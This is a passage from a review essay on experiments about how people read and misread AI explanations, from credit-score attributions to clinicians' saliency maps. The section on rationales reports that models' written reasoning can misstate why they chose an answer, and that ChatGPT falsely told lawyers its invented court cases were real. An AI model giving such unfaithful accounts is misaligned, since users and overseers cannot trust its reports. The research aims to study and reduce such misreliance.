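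When the explanation gave enough information to judge the statement, 85% of participants answered correctly with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the printed model. When it didn't, at most 39% answered correctly, with the counterfactual, and guessing would have given about 33%. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, though it was the right answer four times. With the bar chart and the printed model, those who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't.

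Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that explanations which are easy to understand are also easier to misread. People found the map and the bar chart easy and read too much into both, but they also read too much into the printed model, which they found hard. The study's regression shows no significant difference between the printed model and the two easy formats. There is firmer evidence that understanding an explanation's visible content does little to prevent misreading, since people who did well on the statements an explanation could settle did not do significantly better on those it could not.

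Some of the errors may come from prior knowledge rather than from misreading the chart. One statement was that increasing someone's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. Participants couldn't tell this from the bar chart, which shows how much each input matters but not whether it raises or lowers the risk. But a participant who knew that obesity is linked to diabetes could have answered "true" without looking at the chart.

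In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how people arrive at such answers by interviewing nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The interviewees saw the case of Alex, who had asked for a higher credit limit and received a score of 31. They looked in turn at SHAP attributions, a counterfactual and response curves, which show how the score would change if one input changed. The researchers asked which inputs had mattered most, whether a given input had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could change to score 50. None of the three explanations gave enough information to answer all four questions.

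The interviewees generally read the visible content correctly. When the answer was missing, they rarely said so and instead inferred one from a rule they assumed about how the explanation worked.

| Explanation | Unsupported assumption | Interviewees, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | The size and sign of an attribution show what would happen if the input changed | 4 |
| Attributions | The signs show how to change the inputs to get a better result | 3 |
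| Counterfactual | The inputs that need to change are the ones that mattered most | 7 |
| Counterfactual | The direction of the change shows whether the current value helped or hurt | 4 |
| Response curves | The size or shape of a curve shows how important the input was | 9 |
| Response curves | The height of the curve at the current value shows what the input contributed | 6 |
| Response curves | The same trends hold for other applicants | 9 |

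The two assumptions about attributions lead readers to treat an attribution as advice. One interviewee said of three inputs with negative attributions, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". But a negative attribution doesn't show that a value is too low. An applicant with too many loans would also get a negative attribution for the number of loans, and taking out another could make the score worse.

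Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, a programmers' term for software that hides its inner workings until something goes wrong and the user needs to know about them. An attribution works well for someone who wants to know what moved the score, but someone who wants advice needs to know how the method calculated the number, which the chart doesn't show.

Adding the missing information did not reliably help. The researchers next showed all three explanations on one screen, which together contained the information needed to answer every question. Participants tended to pick a favourite explanation and keep using it. One had used the response curves to decide which inputs mattered most, saw that the attributions seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves could show importance. Another could not understand the attributions and ignored them.

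The interviewees then asked a chatbot questions, and it replied with whichever explanation contained the answer. Its replies did not correct the original mistake either. After reading about attributions, one person still thought that the inputs named in a counterfactual must be the important ones.

### A guide to what an explanation cannot show

Xuan and colleagues suspected that people needed to hear why their inference was wrong as well as see the right answer. They therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, which checks each question against a list of what the explanation on screen can and cannot show. If a user looking at a response curve asks which input matters most, the chatbot replies that the curve comes from changing one input while holding the others fixed, so it doesn't measure how much that input contributed to the current score. It then provides attributions,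 which measure each input's contribution.

They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either attributions or response curves. A third of the participants had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Another third used a cut-down chatbot that stated the limits of the explanation but offered no alternative, and the rest used the full version. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without any help. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". This is how often each group recognised that:

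| Group | Attributions | Response curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that states limits and offers another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full version raised recognition by 37.0 percentage points for attributions and 44.2 for response curves. Stating the limits accounted for 21.0 and 17.9 of those points, respectively, and the second explanation added the rest. All of these differences were statistically significant, but more than a third of the answers were still wrong after the best training. For people who saw attributions, four of the six unanswerable questions were about what would happen if an input changed or what the applicant should do, and two were about the model's behaviour toward all applicants. The result therefore covers both the inference from attribution to advice and the inference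 from local to global behaviour, but does not give a separate rate for each.

People who used the chatbots did better on the four questions that the explanation could answer, which suggests that they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. With the full version, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4% for attributions and by 13.4 points for response curves. Extra time is harder to rule out as a cause, because the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others 10, and no group spent the difference with an ordinary chatbot. The test came immediately after the practice, so the improvement may not last.

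People who saw attributions and learned only about their limits gave them lower ratings for detail than people who had no chatbot did, although the attributions were equally detailed in both groups. A bank that judged its explanations by customer ratings would have a reason to leave the limits out.

### From a pattern in the data to a cause in the world

People ordinarily use "if this had been different, that would not have happened" to say that one thing caused another. A counterfactual explanation has the same form, but most models learn only which things tend to occur together. Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two experiments, with 364 people in total, to test whether this form misleads lay users (*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*). In the first, people who saw counterfactual explanations of a model's predictions became more likely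 to regard the inputs as causes in the real world. In the second, telling people that AI systems capture correlations, which are not necessarily causes, weakened the effect.

Unlike the others, this mistake changes what people believe about the world as well as about the model. A borrower who makes it may conclude that a short credit history makes people unreliable. The remedy, like the chatbot's, is to name the mistaken inference directly, and it also worked only in part.

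### Unfaithful and empty explanations

Outside a laboratory, readers can't check whether an explanation is faithful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the faithfulness of explanations to test whether understanding suffered. Each of the 200 participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, according to whether a particular stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants needed a coloured overlay to find the stretch that determined the class. For some groups, the researchers moved the overlay sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's choice for 20 more without feedback.

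With a fully faithful overlay, participants predicted 69.0% of the choices correctly, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. The reductions at 70% and 55% were substantial, at 0.76 and 0.87 standard deviations below the fully faithful condition. The study could not establish whether the small reduction at 85% was real, and moving from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Faithfulness therefore matters, but below some level an explanation may help so little that making it worse changes nothing. All the groups had an overlay, so the experiment can't show whether a bad one is worse than none.

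A faithful explanation didn't guarantee understanding either. Of the 51 people who received one, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 choices. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule the AI followed, while nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words.

Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with the fully faithful overlay, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% and 37% in the two groups that scored close to chance. Individuals' ratings were somewhat related to their accuracy when the overlay was fully faithful, but mostly unrelated when it was not.

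Placebic explanations, named after placebos, have no useful content. The idea comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people will accept an uninformative excuse if the inconvenience is small. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested placebic explanations in a study of 189 people learning to choose the best age to start claiming US Social Security payments. After each practice case, one group received real advice, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group received sentences that only restated the answer, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". A third group saw the right answers with no explanation.

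In the test that followed, people who had received real explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those who had received empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had received none. Empty explanations were therefore no more useful than none. Yet the groups with real and empty explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent. Two of the three survey items used to measure this satisfaction asked whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it, so the result is weaker evidence about the explanations than it might seem. Shymanski and colleagues had also expected empty explanations to make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation would, but found no such effect.

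Earlier experiments reviewed by Shymanski and colleagues also had conflicting results. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations raised trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as real explanations did. Two years later Bingjie Liu found that empty explanations raised trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when people thought they came from a machine. These studies show that readers may be satisfied with an explanation without learning anything from it, but not that people will accept any explanation from a computer.

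### From description to endorsement

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) comes closest to testing the normative reading directly. It uses a model that almost nobody would defend, built for the study to predict whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. The model predicts that Black men will fail and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time because most candidates pass, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

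Each of the 83 participants saw eight candidates with the model's predictions, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy, and a third saw those statistics plus charts comparing the candidate with others and profiles of three similar candidates. All the added information was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

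The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two, and reported more trust in it than the first group did. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9, while both groups with more information rated it at 4.8. One participant wrote, "It's fair in that it has no racial or gender bias." The groups did not differ significantly on the other three measures of perceived fairness, which were gender bias, bias in general and the model's ethics.

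More description did lead to more endorsement here, but perhaps because participants were mistaken about what the model used. The charts covered grades and test scores, and Correll and colleagues included them partly to suggest that the model used these. No participant fully worked out what it did use. Someone who calls the model fair because they wrongly think it relies on law-school grades is applying a sensible standard to a factual mistake. In a pure normative reading, the person would know what the model had done and take that as showing that it was right. We can't tell from the experiment which of these explains the participants' endorsement.

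The same problem affects an older study. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 41 people with relevant expertise whether they would trust a model designed to help judges with bail decisions. Some of them saw misleading explanations. Their trust depended mainly on whether the explanation included race and gender, and the misleading versions led them to trust a model that people found untrustworthy when they could see how it really worked. These readers checked the explanation against their own standard, that bail should not depend on race or gender, rather than accepting it as a justification in itself, but the misleading versions gave them false information to check. They may have gone too far in treating the absence of those two factors as enough, but the study asked about trust in the model, not whether any bail decision was right.

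Descriptions can also lead readers to judge a model unfavourably. Some of the lenders in the study by Chromik and colleagues assumed that an input would always push the risk in the same direction, and called the model's behaviour illogical when it did not. They judged the model by whether it matched their intuitions, the habit that worried Selbst and Barocas.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) describes the normative reading most explicitly. It reports that users frequently equated "understandable" decisions with "fair" ones. But this observation came from an experiment on trust that relied on participants' own ratings and a fairly small sample.

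A proper test would first establish that readers know what the model used and what the explanation leaves out. It would then ask them whether the decision was right, and compare their answers with those of people who had the same facts about the case but no explanation. The test would need both defensible and indefensible decisions. Xuan and colleagues already have most of this method. Their ten questions did not ask whether the applicant deserved a higher credit limit, but the correct answer would also have been "cannot tell from this explanation".

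## Experiments on whether explanations make people trust wrong answers

An explanation may make readers more willing to accept a decision even if it doesn't help them tell whether the decision was right. To test this, researchers have mostly used questions with a correct answer so they can count how often people accept a wrong one.

### A small rise in trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies, mainly of systems that do not generate text or images. They found a correlation of 0.194 between how explainable a system was and how much its users trusted it (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.210). They call this correlation moderate in the abstract but weak in the body of the paper, where they follow the convention that 0.1 to 0.3 is weak. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability statistically accounts for less than 4% of the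 variation in trust.

The correlation also varies widely between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the true correlation across settings at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. On those figures, the correlation in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38. A bank that added explanations to its loan software might see no change in trust or quite a large one.

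More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. Atf and Lewis distinguish a user's trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. They quote Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who point out that understanding a model may lead people to distrust it, which is a good result if the model is bad. In the pooled figure, though, a study in which people came to trust an unreliable system counts as a success for explanations.

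People's trust ratings are also an uncertain guide to their behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows claims from a language model's answers about scholarly papers beside the evidence for them. The 26 participants used both this interface and an ordinary one. When they saw the evidence, their reported trust in the model was 0.44 standard deviations lower, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. This may be because several participants were short of time and made few edits to the model's text. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

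### Agreement with right and wrong advice alike

Some simple arithmetic shows how an explanation can improve people's results without improving their judgement. Suppose that a system is right in a share p of cases, and that people accept a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. The share of answers that they judge correctly is:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If an explanation makes people accept both right and wrong answers more often, by the same amount d, their accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × d, where p is the share of the system's answers that are right. If both acceptance rates rise by ten percentage points, accuracy goes up by eight points with a system that is right 90% of the time, stays the same with one that is right half the time, and falls by four points with one that is right 30% of the time. In all three cases, people accept more answers but are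 no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies in favour of explanations used systems much more accurate than their users. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI system and its explanations. The system alone scored 87.0%, so participants would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

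Bansal and colleagues picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. In every condition, people and AI together did better than either did alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing confidence alone. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was right, so the gains when the AI was right and the losses when it was wrong almost cancelled out.

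In a pilot with 150 people, the effect was weaker when the program highlighted words supporting the opposite verdict as well as its own. Bansal and colleagues suggest that with one-sided highlighting, a reader could stop at the praise in a review's first sentence and miss the complaint at the end. But two-sided highlighting did not improve overall accuracy, and a later version that explained the alternative only when the AI was unsure did not do significantly better than the other kinds of explanation.

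Agreement with the AI is a rough measure, because a person who accepts a wrong answer might have given the same answer without help. Most of the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask people to answer before they see the AI's answer. Researchers can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI's is wrong. By these and similar measures, explanations that highlight influential inputs or show similar past cases did not affect appropriate reliance.

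### Rationales that argue for an answer

The sentences a language model writes in support of its answer are usually an argument, unlike a highlighted word in a beer review. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan, et al., 2025) defines an explanation from such a model as text that "describes why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model output" it. People who read this text as a reason for the answer are therefore reading it as written, but they can't tell from it whether the reason is good or whether it had anything to do with how the model arrived at the answer.

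Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanation of an answer has nothing to do with how the model produced that answer. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and produces more text, with no access to a record of the computation behind the first result. Sarkar thinks even "justification" is too generous a word for this text, and describes it as a sample from texts shaped like justifications. His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were and that legal databases contained them.

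A reasoning trace is a harder case for Sarkar's argument, because the model writes it before the answer and then uses it as input. The trace can therefore affect the answer, but it may still be an incomplete or inaccurate account of how the model reached it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct option always came first. The models then chose the first option more often, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite more recent work that found unfaithful traces in models trained specifically to reason. They also cite experiments in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace instead of the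 trace itself, which puts the reader further from the computation.

Readers have little chance of noticing that an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw one response at a time found those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with faithful ones. This may do no harm in a mathematics problem, since a derivation can be valid even if the model got its answer another way. It is more serious when a loan is refused, because an explanation that mentions only income could be a reasonable argument for refusing and still not tell the applicant whether the model had used her postcode.

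### Five ways to present an exam answer

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of written explanation on problems where people could follow an argument but could not easily check the answer. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them right and four wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every judgement they got right.

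The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- the model's full reasoning trace
- a short summary of the trace, written by another model
- a one-sided explanation, from a model instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was not
- a two-sided explanation, giving reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not

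| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

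The share of wrong answers accepted also follows from two other figures in the paper. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were right:

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the answer alone, this is 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 58% for the one-sided explanation, 55% for the trace, 52% for the summary and 47% for the two-sided explanation. These percentages differ slightly from those in the table because the paper's tables are not quite consistent.

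Palod and colleagues define false trust, the last column, as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group with no explanation, which seems to contradict the other columns. Out of 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people given a one-sided explanation accept 74 of the right answers and 58 of the wrong ones, so 43.9% of the answers they accept are wrong. People given the answer alone accept about 60 and 54, so 47.3% are wrong. The one-sided explanation led people to accept more wrong answers, but it lowered the percentage because it also led them to accept many more right ones. Measuring whether an explanation helps people catch mistakes requires the share of wrong answers that they accept, not the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

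False trust was lower with traces and with one-sided explanations than with the answer alone, contrary to the claim in the paper's introduction that both significantly increased it. The regressions don't test this claim, because they compare each of the other conditions only with the two-sided explanation. Only one of those comparisons is significant for the share of wrong answers accepted. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with the two-sided one (p = 0.017), but this would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level after a standard correction for making four comparisons. People who saw both sides also made more correct judgements overall than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), but that difference would not be significant after the same correction either.

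Each percentage of right or wrong answers accepted is based on about 100 judgements, so its margin of error is around ten percentage points. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that giving people arguments for both sides protects them better than giving them arguments for one, but it does not establish that a trace or a one-sided explanation makes people accept more wrong answers than they would without one.

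The balance also depends on how often the system is wrong, which Palod and colleagues fixed at half. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, the one-sided explanation would lead to more correct judgements than the two-sided one for any system that was right more than about 64% of the time. People would accept more of the right answers, but also more of the wrong ones. Whether that is better overall depends on how much damage a wrong answer does.

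Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. In the one-sided group, 83% of responses were yes, compared with 72% for the two-sided explanation, 64% for the summary and 57% for the trace. But a different model had written the one-sided explanation from the finished answer, so it had no connection with how the original model reached that answer. Participants in the one-sided group who said yes took an argument that the answer was right as a description of how the model had found it, which is the opposite of the mistake in a normative reading.

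### Flaws that readers miss

Unlike exam questions, many of the decisions that people want justified have no answer that is right regardless of opinion. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied moral judgements, where the explanation has to be a justification. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture and a short description of a situation, a model's verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step, introduced a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

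| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants trusted the system less when they noticed a planted error in its reasoning. Those who spotted the error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning. But most participants did not notice when steps were missing, much as readers in Xuan and colleagues' tests seldom noticed when an explanation lacked the information they needed. Missing steps were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six current models had written for similar scenes. The models were worse at detecting missing steps than other flaws.

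Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system were strongly correlated (0.82). Park and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people trust a model mainly because they like its conclusions. But people may also stop agreeing with a conclusion because they notice a flaw in the argument, and the researchers accept that they have not shown that agreement makes people less attentive. Their detection rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because every participant had to say whether the reasoning contained an error, and people who use a chatbot at home aren't usually asked that.

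The study also varied the tone of the reasoning by swapping words such as "might" for words such as "definitely". With hedged wording, 50.4% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 40.5% for confident wording. Their stated trust hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed this effect. However, these averages seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop in reported errors may reflect fewer false alarms.

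### Evidence within reach

Kim and colleagues tested whether links to sources help people catch errors that a fluent explanation would hide. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity, and varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included links.

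Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, as in Bansal and colleagues' study. Links increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contain contradictions, so something else about those three questions might have made people rely less on the answers.

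It isn't clear why the links helped, because participants rarely clicked on them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the click rate at 22 to 28% and suggest that people may have been responding to the sites' reputation rather than the pages' contents. In their own experiment, they left out the sources' names and put the evidence on the same screen as the answer. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims that fact-checkers had investigated, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw an AI system's verdict and its degree of certainty, and could open two documents with a click. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

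One group also saw an argument for the verdict, and a second saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. The third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty figure. People used a wrong verdict 39.5% of the time with the argument, 32.1% with the explanation of uncertainty and 35.5% with the restatement. The differences were not significant for either wrong or right verdicts.

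Overall, 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim. The figure was 83% in the group without a real explanation and between 55% and 57% in the other two groups, so some people apparently treated the explanation as a substitute for reading. Several participants said they had looked for statistics as a sign that an unnamed source was reliable, though an unreliable document can also contain statistics.

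Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead people to accept wrong answers when people can see the evidence. That is a reasonable reading, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that it made the difference. The available choices may also matter, since "do more research" gave doubtful participants an alternative that the exam problems lacked. There may also be a small effect that the study could not detect. People used wrong verdicts four percentage points more often with the argument than with the restatement. The difference between the one-sided explanation and the answer alone in Palod and colleagues' experiment was almost the same, and neither study was large enough to distinguish a four-point difference from zero.

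### Explanations that helped

The same explanation can help one person and harm another, depending on the mistake each is about to make. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) ran experiments in which lay people each answered 30 school science questions and, in a separate version, doctors made diagnoses. For every question, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of ten. Participants who had just reported high trust were more likely to accept a wrong AI answer on the next question, and those who had reported low trust were more likely to reject a right one.

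Srinivasan and Thomason therefore matched the explanation to the person's level of trust. When trust was below five, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and when trust was above eight, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. Across the science and medical versions, the supporting reasons reduced rejection of right answers by 13 to 31% when trust was low. The opposing reasons reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 to 23% when trust was high. In both cases, people's final decisions became more accurate.

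Giving the same kind of explanation every time worked less well and was sometimes harmful. When the AI was overconfident, participants with high trust did worse if they always saw opposing reasons than if they saw none. The researchers suspect that people stop weighing objections carefully when every answer comes with some. They also think that people who constantly see supporting reasons encounter many misleading arguments and eventually stop believing any of them.

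Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Participants who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before making their final choice. In another experiment, a ten-second pause with no explanation led trusting participants to accept fewer wrong answers. This fits the review by Raees and Papangelis, which lists second opinions and "cognitive forcing" (designs that make people think before they can accept the AI's answer) among the methods that improved appropriate reliance.

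A system that adjusts its explanations to the user's trust needs a measure of that trust. Srinivasan and Thomason asked users to rate their trust after every question, which few people would put up with at work, and inferring trust from behaviour alone was not accurate enough to replace the rating. Sarkar's proposal is easier to carry out. A chatbot asked to explain itself would say that it can't explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its answer.

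The two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' study come closest to testing this idea, and they prevented people from accepting wrong answers more effectively than one-sided ones did. But a model that has to criticize every answer will sometimes have no real error to report. The argument against one correct solution to a calculus problem mostly listed mistakes someone might have made, such as forgetting to halve a result. Participants in that study saw at most eight such lists. Constant objections worked less well in Srinivasan and Thomason's study, where participants answered 30 questions.

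## Trials with clinicians

The lay readers in these experiments had little information beyond the system's answer and its explanation. A doctor who gets a model's diagnosis from a chest X-ray can also look at the X-ray, and knows what pneumonia looks like. Clinicians should therefore be better placed than lay readers to use an explanation to catch a model's mistakes.

A trial with clinicians can measure accuracy, reliance, and how confident clinicians are that they could give a colleague or a patient good reasons for a decision. A normative reading should show up most clearly in this confidence, because a doctor who takes a heatmap as a justification will feel better able to defend the diagnosis. Most of the trials below measured accuracy and several measured reliance, but none measured this confidence.

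### Saliency maps that marked the wrong place

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one of the largest trials in JAMA in 2023. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Their accuracy was 73.0% on two cases without AI. On six more cases they saw a model's predictions, and a randomly chosen half of them also saw saliency maps.

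For three of the six cases, the researchers used models that they had deliberately biased. One of these gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the saliency map marks bones, whose density is a sign of age, and not the lungs. The table shows how far accuracy moved from the baseline, in percentage points:

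| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who had maps did 2.3 points better than those without (the table's figures are rounded), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore did not show that the maps helped, though it can't rule out that they prevented more than half of the damage. Without maps, most of the damage came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients didn't have (a loss of specificity). Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the maps to be obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to notice.

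The simplest interpretation is that most clinicians made little use of the maps, whatever the maps showed. If they had taken any map as a sign that the model had worked properly, those who saw maps should have followed the biased models more often and made more mistakes than those who saw none, but they made slightly fewer. The clinicians also don't seem to have checked whether the maps marked the lungs. If they had, the maps should have helped far more with the biased models than with the standard one, where they added 1.5 points.

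Other interpretations remain possible because the trial recorded clinicians' diagnoses but not how they interpreted the maps. Some may have found the maps reassuring while others found them suspicious, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means, and some may not have known that a map of the bones counts against a diagnosis of pneumonia. Others may have assumed that the model could detect something they could not.

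A smaller study found a similar problem with several kinds of explanation. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted half of the false AI diagnoses, and they made the most false diagnoses themselves when shown heatmaps. But they saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each kind of explanation, so the differences between explanations may reflect how hard the cases were.

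### Where doctors look

Eye tracking gives some idea of whether doctors use explanations. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) studied 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulation suite, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation beside four kinds of explanation and could change their doses.

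*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that doctors in a simulation stopped unsafe AI recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop every unsafe one. A human colleague could persuade a minority of them to follow an unsafe recommendation. The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, and the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. The doctors may have recognised a dangerous dose from their own training, without needing the explanations.

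In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation designed to make people look at the X-ray again. Their 56 participants, from medical students to senior doctors, judged whether each of 24 X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The researchers wrote the AI's advice beforehand and made it wrong in six cases. Half the participants could open a card that named the part of the image to check and the sign to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung.

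When the advice was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for participants without the card. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds compared with 4.3. They rejected the wrong advice 56.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% for those without the card, but Han and colleagues do not treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis.

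The card is more like Swartout's justifications than like a saliency map. It gives a medical sign relevant to the diagnosis, so a doctor can look for the sign and notice if it is missing. It contains nothing about how a model reached its answer, and no model produced the answers in this experiment.

### Judging the model by one's own method

Some clinicians read explanations closely and may judge them as they would a colleague's reasoning. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so none of them had been trained to estimate age by eye.

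Each participant judged 65 images alone, then with a model's predictions, then with predictions and explanations, with at least a day between stages. The "this looks like that" explanations matched regions of the image with similar regions in training images.

| | Alone | With predictions | With explanations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
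| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
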